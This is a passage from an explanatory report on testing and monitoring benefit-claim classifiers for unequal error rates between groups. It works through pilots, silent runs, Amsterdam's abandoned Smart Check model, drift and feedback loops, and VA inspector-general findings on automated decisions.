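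Whether to stop using the classifier altogether depends on what would replace it. Suppose qualifying people used to wait 100 days. With the classifier, those it flags wait 15 days and the rest wait 110, because flagged claims jump ahead of them. The average wait is 34 days in group A and 48 in group B. Switching the classifier off would make the groups equal by making both wait longer, 100 days, which is called leveling down. The agency would do better to keep the classifier and add staff to shorten the wait for unflagged claims, because the qualifying people it misses now wait 10 days longer than before.

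The case for stopping is much stronger when a flag harms the person flagged. An honest claimant gains nothing from being investigated. A fraud detector that repeatedly singles out one group is hard to defend if random checks or a simple written rule would find nearly as much fraud. An agency should also stop if it has no trustworthy labels and no way to get them, because without them it can't tell whether any adjustment has helped. When deciding whether to continue, it should disregard money already spent on the software.

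Stopping doesn't help the people whom the classifier has already missed. In the example, the 1,720 unflagged claims include 105 from qualifying people in group B, and reading all 1,720 would take 860 hours at half an hour each. The agency could start with pending files that lack a scan, where the missed claims are most likely to be.

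## Testing in pilots and in live use

A classifier that passes every test on stored files can still treat groups unequally on new ones. Stored files usually include everything that arrived before the decision, but a live classifier may score a claim on the day it comes in. If one group's medical records tend to arrive later, a test on stored files will understate the gap between groups. The substance misuse classifier SMART-AI avoids this problem because Afshar and colleagues used only first-day notes.

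### Silent runs

In a silent run, the classifier scores live claims, but officials decide them as usual without seeing the results. The software saves each score, the text it processed and its version number. After officials have decided the claims, the agency counts the classifier's errors in each group.

Nobody saw the flags, so they can't have affected the decisions or their speed, unlike the flags in the comparison of quick approvals at Social Security. The officials' decisions may still be biased, so a sample of them needs blind re-review.

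The run has to last long enough to include enough qualifying people from the smallest group, and nobody benefits from the software during that time. If the agency receives 10,000 claims a month with the same mix as in the earlier example, about 300 qualifying people a month come from group B. Finding the 128 people needed to distinguish miss rates of 17 and 32 percent then takes about two weeks, and finding the 1,100 needed to distinguish 20 from 25 percent takes nearly four months.

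### Pilots with officials

A silent run, in which officials don't see the flags, can't show how they will act on them. Suppose 100 people in each group qualify for the fast track and the classifier flags 80 of each. If officials act on 90 percent of the flags in group A but 75 percent in group B, then 72 people in group A and 60 in group B get the fast track, even though the classifier missed 20 in each group. A pilot can detect this difference if the agency shows the flags for a random half of the claims, hides them for the rest, and compares decisions and waiting times by group.

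An experiment with Colorado's unemployment agency illustrates why the comparison should be with claims that officials handle at the same time. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model that drafts follow-up questions for claimants and employers. Eight officials wrote questions for past claims, using the model in alternate weeks. Reviewers then compared the drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

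The reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54 percent of comparisons, and the original questions in 31 percent. But they had no clear preference between the drafts that officials wrote with the model and those they wrote without it, and the average time differed by only four seconds. Even without the model, the officials in the trial wrote better questions than the agency had originally sent, perhaps because they were more skilled, had no backlog or knew that someone was watching.

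The researchers chose the 200 claims to include a mix of races, ethnicities, genders and preferred languages. Their article compares officials with one another but reports no results by claimant group, so it can't show whether the model's questions were worse for, say, Spanish speakers. Magesh and colleagues conclude that agencies need to keep testing after deployment.

Even if a pilot is exempt from the usual US testing requirements, the agency should decide in advance what gap would end it.

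### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, for checking welfare applications and abandoned it after a pilot. Smart Check was not a text classifier. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post, describes it as an "explainable boosting machine" that used 15 criteria. This type of model learns a separate contribution for each criterion and adds them up, so its builders can inspect every part of the score.

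Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to select applications for closer examination, so the main harm to avoid was wrongly flagging honest applicants. The city had good reason to be careful, because an algorithm had played a leading role in a Dutch childcare benefits scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes a Rotterdam model that targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

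Tests before launch found bias, which The Digital Speaker says was against migrants and men. The city reweighted the training data and ran a pilot on live applications. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city then scrapped the system. The Digital Speaker says the bias in the pilot was now against Dutch nationals and women. The city also found the model ineffective, according to the Pulitzer Center.

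The new gap may have appeared because the correction fitted the old cases but not the new ones. Suppose the original model wrongly flagged 12 percent of honest migrants and 8 percent of honest Dutch nationals in the old files, and reweighting brought both rates to 10 percent. Suppose also that the original model would have wrongly flagged 10 percent of honest migrants and 9 percent of honest Dutch nationals among the new applicants. The same correction would then lower the migrants' rate to 8 percent and raise the Dutch nationals' rate to 11 percent, reversing the gap. If the pilot was small, the new gap could also be due to chance.

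The trial is good evidence that a fix can work on stored cases and fail on live ones, but weaker evidence about how often that happens, especially with text. Amsterdam at least looked for the problem. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Rotterdam said it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's social security agency CNAF confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

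### A monitoring plan

After launch, the agency needs a fixed schedule of checks. This schedule is for a fast-track classifier at an agency with 10,000 claims a month and a 5-point limit on the gap between groups. The numbers are suggestions, and a smaller agency would have to combine several months of claims.

| Compare by group | How often | Cases | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims flagged | Weekly | All | One group's rate moves 5 points from its average for the past quarter |
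| Files with missing or unreadable pages | Weekly | All | The share rises by half in one group |
| False negative rate | Monthly | 100 flagged and 300 unflagged claims per group, reviewed blind | A gap above 5 points calls for a larger sample; if it persists there and the interval excludes zero, the agency acts |
| Share of flags that officials act on | Monthly | All flagged claims | A gap above 5 points |
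| Calibration near the threshold | Quarterly | Three months of reviewed claims | One group's scores are off by 10 points |
| Errors of the old and new versions | Before each update | The same recent reviewed claims | The new version puts the gap above 5 points |

Reviewers have to read unflagged claims because that is the only way to find people the classifier missed. Here is the monthly calculation with invented results.

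| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims | 2,000 | 300 |
| Qualify, of 100 flagged claims reviewed | 85 | 75 |
| Estimated qualifying people flagged | 1,700 | 225 |
| Unflagged claims | 6,000 | 1,700 |
| Qualify, of 300 unflagged claims reviewed | 15 | 12 |
| Estimated qualifying people missed | 300 | 68 |
| False negative rate | 300 / 2,000 = 15% | 68 / 293 = 23% |

The gap is 8 points, which is over the limit, but the margin of error is about 12 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged claims, because each group's estimate depends on only 12 or 15 people. If reviewers read another 900 unflagged claims from each group and found the same rates, the margin would fall to about 6 points. The true gap would then probably be between 2 and 14 points, and the agency should return group B's unflagged claims to staff and look for the cause. Reading the extra 1,800 claims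 would take 900 hours at half an hour each.

The larger sample also protects against false alarms, which become more likely with repeated tests, just as they do when testing many groups. If each monthly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46 percent.

For a fraud detector, the agency should apply the same limits to the false positive rate and review more of the flagged cases. It still needs to check unflagged cases at random to learn how much fraud the model misses.

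### Drift and feedback

Drift can make a classifier's scores wrong even if nobody changes the software. Questionnaires identified substance misuse in 3.5 percent of patients in SMART-AI's training data, from late 2017 to 2019, and in 6.0 percent in 2020, during the pandemic, so SMART-AI's scores would have tended to underestimate risk. If the higher rate was the only change, each patient's odds of misuse rose by a factor of about 1.8, and a score of 30 percent should have been 43 percent.

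Afshar and colleagues recalibrated the model for this reason. In their discussion, they report the change in prevalence as "from 70% to 54%", but in their results those figures are the shares of patients whom staff screened, and misuse among the screened patients rose.

The drop in screening could explain the rise if staff had concentrated on patients they suspected of misuse. But the classifier flagged similar shares of screened and unscreened hospital stays in 2020 (about 6.4 and 6.7 percent), which is some evidence against this. An agency whose base rate changes should make a similar check before it recalibrates, and count errors by group again afterward.

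Changes in the law can cause drift suddenly. In 2010 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began presuming that military service had caused certain diseases linked to the herbicide Agent Orange. Thomas notes that the VA then had to decide 260,000 new and previously denied claims. A classifier trained on the earlier refusals would have learned the wrong answer for those diseases, and most of those affected would have been Vietnam veterans.

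Feedback occurs when a model's output helps to determine the labels used to train its next version. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups receive a benefit, and 20 in each group commit fraud. A model selects 800 people in group A and 200 in group B for investigation, and investigators find 16 cases of fraud in group A and 4 in group B. If developers label everyone else honest, group A appears to commit four times as much fraud as group B, and the next version may select even more people from group A.

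If the investigators chose people at random within each group, developers can correct for this by dividing each count by the share investigated, which gives 16 / 0.8 and 4 / 0.2, or 20 in both groups. In practice, the model selects the people it scores as most suspicious, so the correction fails. The agency should therefore investigate a small random sample regardless of score, and record whether each label came from that sample. The monthly review of unflagged claims serves the same purpose for a fast track.

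### Automation at Veterans Affairs

VA has published figures on speed and accuracy, but they don't compare groups. Besides the shorter waits described earlier, Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* reports that VA decided over 94 percent of issues (individual medical conditions within a claim) correctly as of March 2026. Only 83.31 percent of whole claims were correct.

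The two figures are compatible. If a claim has three issues and each has a 94 percent chance of a correct decision, the chance that all three are correct is 83 percent. With five issues it is 73 percent. A group whose members typically claim for more conditions would therefore have errors in a larger share of its claims, even if VA decided each issue equally well for everyone.

The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, reports that VA has missed its target of 98 percent accuracy on issues for more than a decade. Accuracy was close to 97 percent in spring 2022, and some people blame the later decline on the many new employees VA hired around that time. The figures come from specialists who check three to five random claims per employee each month. These figures measure the combined work of staff and software, so they can't isolate the error rate of Automated Decision Support, the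 tool that gathers evidence.

Staff say that the claims software does make errors, as in the complaints that Hogan reported in November 2026. A former employee told The War Horse that Automated Decision Support was "really hit or miss", although it helped him process claims faster. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that a member of Congress had heard from VA employees about incorrect information from claims software. These accounts are credible evidence that errors occur, but they don't show how common the errors are.

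Katz (2026), in *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes*, reports that the number of pending requests for a second review has doubled since President Trump took office. The number could rise because VA makes more decisions or takes longer to finish reviews, so the increase doesn't establish that accuracy fell. VA says the share of decisions people appeal has stayed at about 11 percent.

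The best evidence of error concerns a different system, which grants monthly payments to the families of veterans who died from service-related conditions. It extracts data from scanned documents and applies fixed rules, and it can grant a claim without any human involvement. (When a VA official told Congress in July that a trained employee decides every claim, as FedScoop reported, he was talking about disability claims.)

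The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of an estimated 8,100 automatic grants from September 2023 through August 2024. It estimated that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 had a legal or procedural defect, such as an incomplete list of evidence, though the evidence still supported most of the grants. Errors that led to improper payments affected at least 2 percent of the decisions and cost at least $2.7 million.

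VA's own checks had missed much of this because its checklist for automated decisions left out many legal requirements. An analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020, but VA closed the report that month without changing the system. The inspector general found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025.

The review sampled only granted claims. When the system can't grant a claim, it sends the claim to staff, so the review could not show whether the system passes over valid claims from one group more often than another. The review's findings also don't break down errors by race, sex or age.

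Thomas's July 2026 testimony for the Government Accountability Office warns that even the designers of generative AI may not fully understand how it produces an output, which could make it harder for VA to detect errors. The office's framework for responsible AI includes monitoring over time, but the testimony gives no error rates for VA's AI and no comparison between groups.

This evidence shows that errors occur, but not whether they affect some groups of veterans more than others. VA could find out by adding each veteran's group to the results of its existing monthly checks.

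### What outsiders can learn about vendors' tests

A system is even harder to judge when a vendor does the testing. Medicare's WISeR program uses AI to evaluate prior authorization requests, in which a doctor asks for approval before providing a service. In *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) describe how the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued the government in March 2026 for information about the program. The group has since published two sets of records, the second with more than 800 pages.

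According to Cohen and Guariglia, the first set of records showed delays, denials of care and reports of patient harm. Such records can show that a program has serious problems, but they don't provide an error rate. To find a gap between groups, an outsider would need the outcome of every request, each patient's group, and a second judgment on a sample of approvals and refusals. US public records law also lets agencies withhold confidential commercial information, which could include a vendor's test results.

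In response to a records request, Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of Smart Check and data on how the model had evaluated real applicants. An agency that buys a classifier can make similar scrutiny possible through its contract, which should require the vendor to supply the score for every case, let the agency run its own test files, and give notice before changing the model.

### What the record of tests should contain

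A reviewer who wasn't involved in the work needs enough detail to repeat the main calculations. For each version of the classifier, the record should contain:

- **Purpose:** what a flag leads to, which error does the most harm, and the limit on the group gap, with the date when the agency set it.
- **Cases:** where the test files came from, their dates, how the agency selected them, and which documents were available when the classifier scored them.
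- **Labels:** who made each judgment, whether they had seen the score or the earlier decision, and how often reviewers disagreed in each group.
- **Groups:** how the agency learned or predicted each person's group, and how many people it could not assign.
- **Results:** the number of true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in each group, with confidence intervals. Percentages alone don't let a reviewer check the arithmetic or notice that a rate depends on eight people.
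- **Failures:** every test the agency ran, including those on versions it rejected. Otherwise it could try ten thresholds and report only the one that passed.
- **Live use:** the dates of the silent run and the pilot, what officials did with the flags, and the monthly samples of flagged and unflagged cases.
- **Changes:** each update to the model, prompt, threshold or rules, and each reported defect, with the name of whoever closed it and the reason.

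The agency can publish most of this without identifying anyone, although it may have to combine very small groups. The files should stay private, but an independent reviewer needs access to a random sample of them, because no one can tell from a table of errors whether the labels used to count them were wrong.
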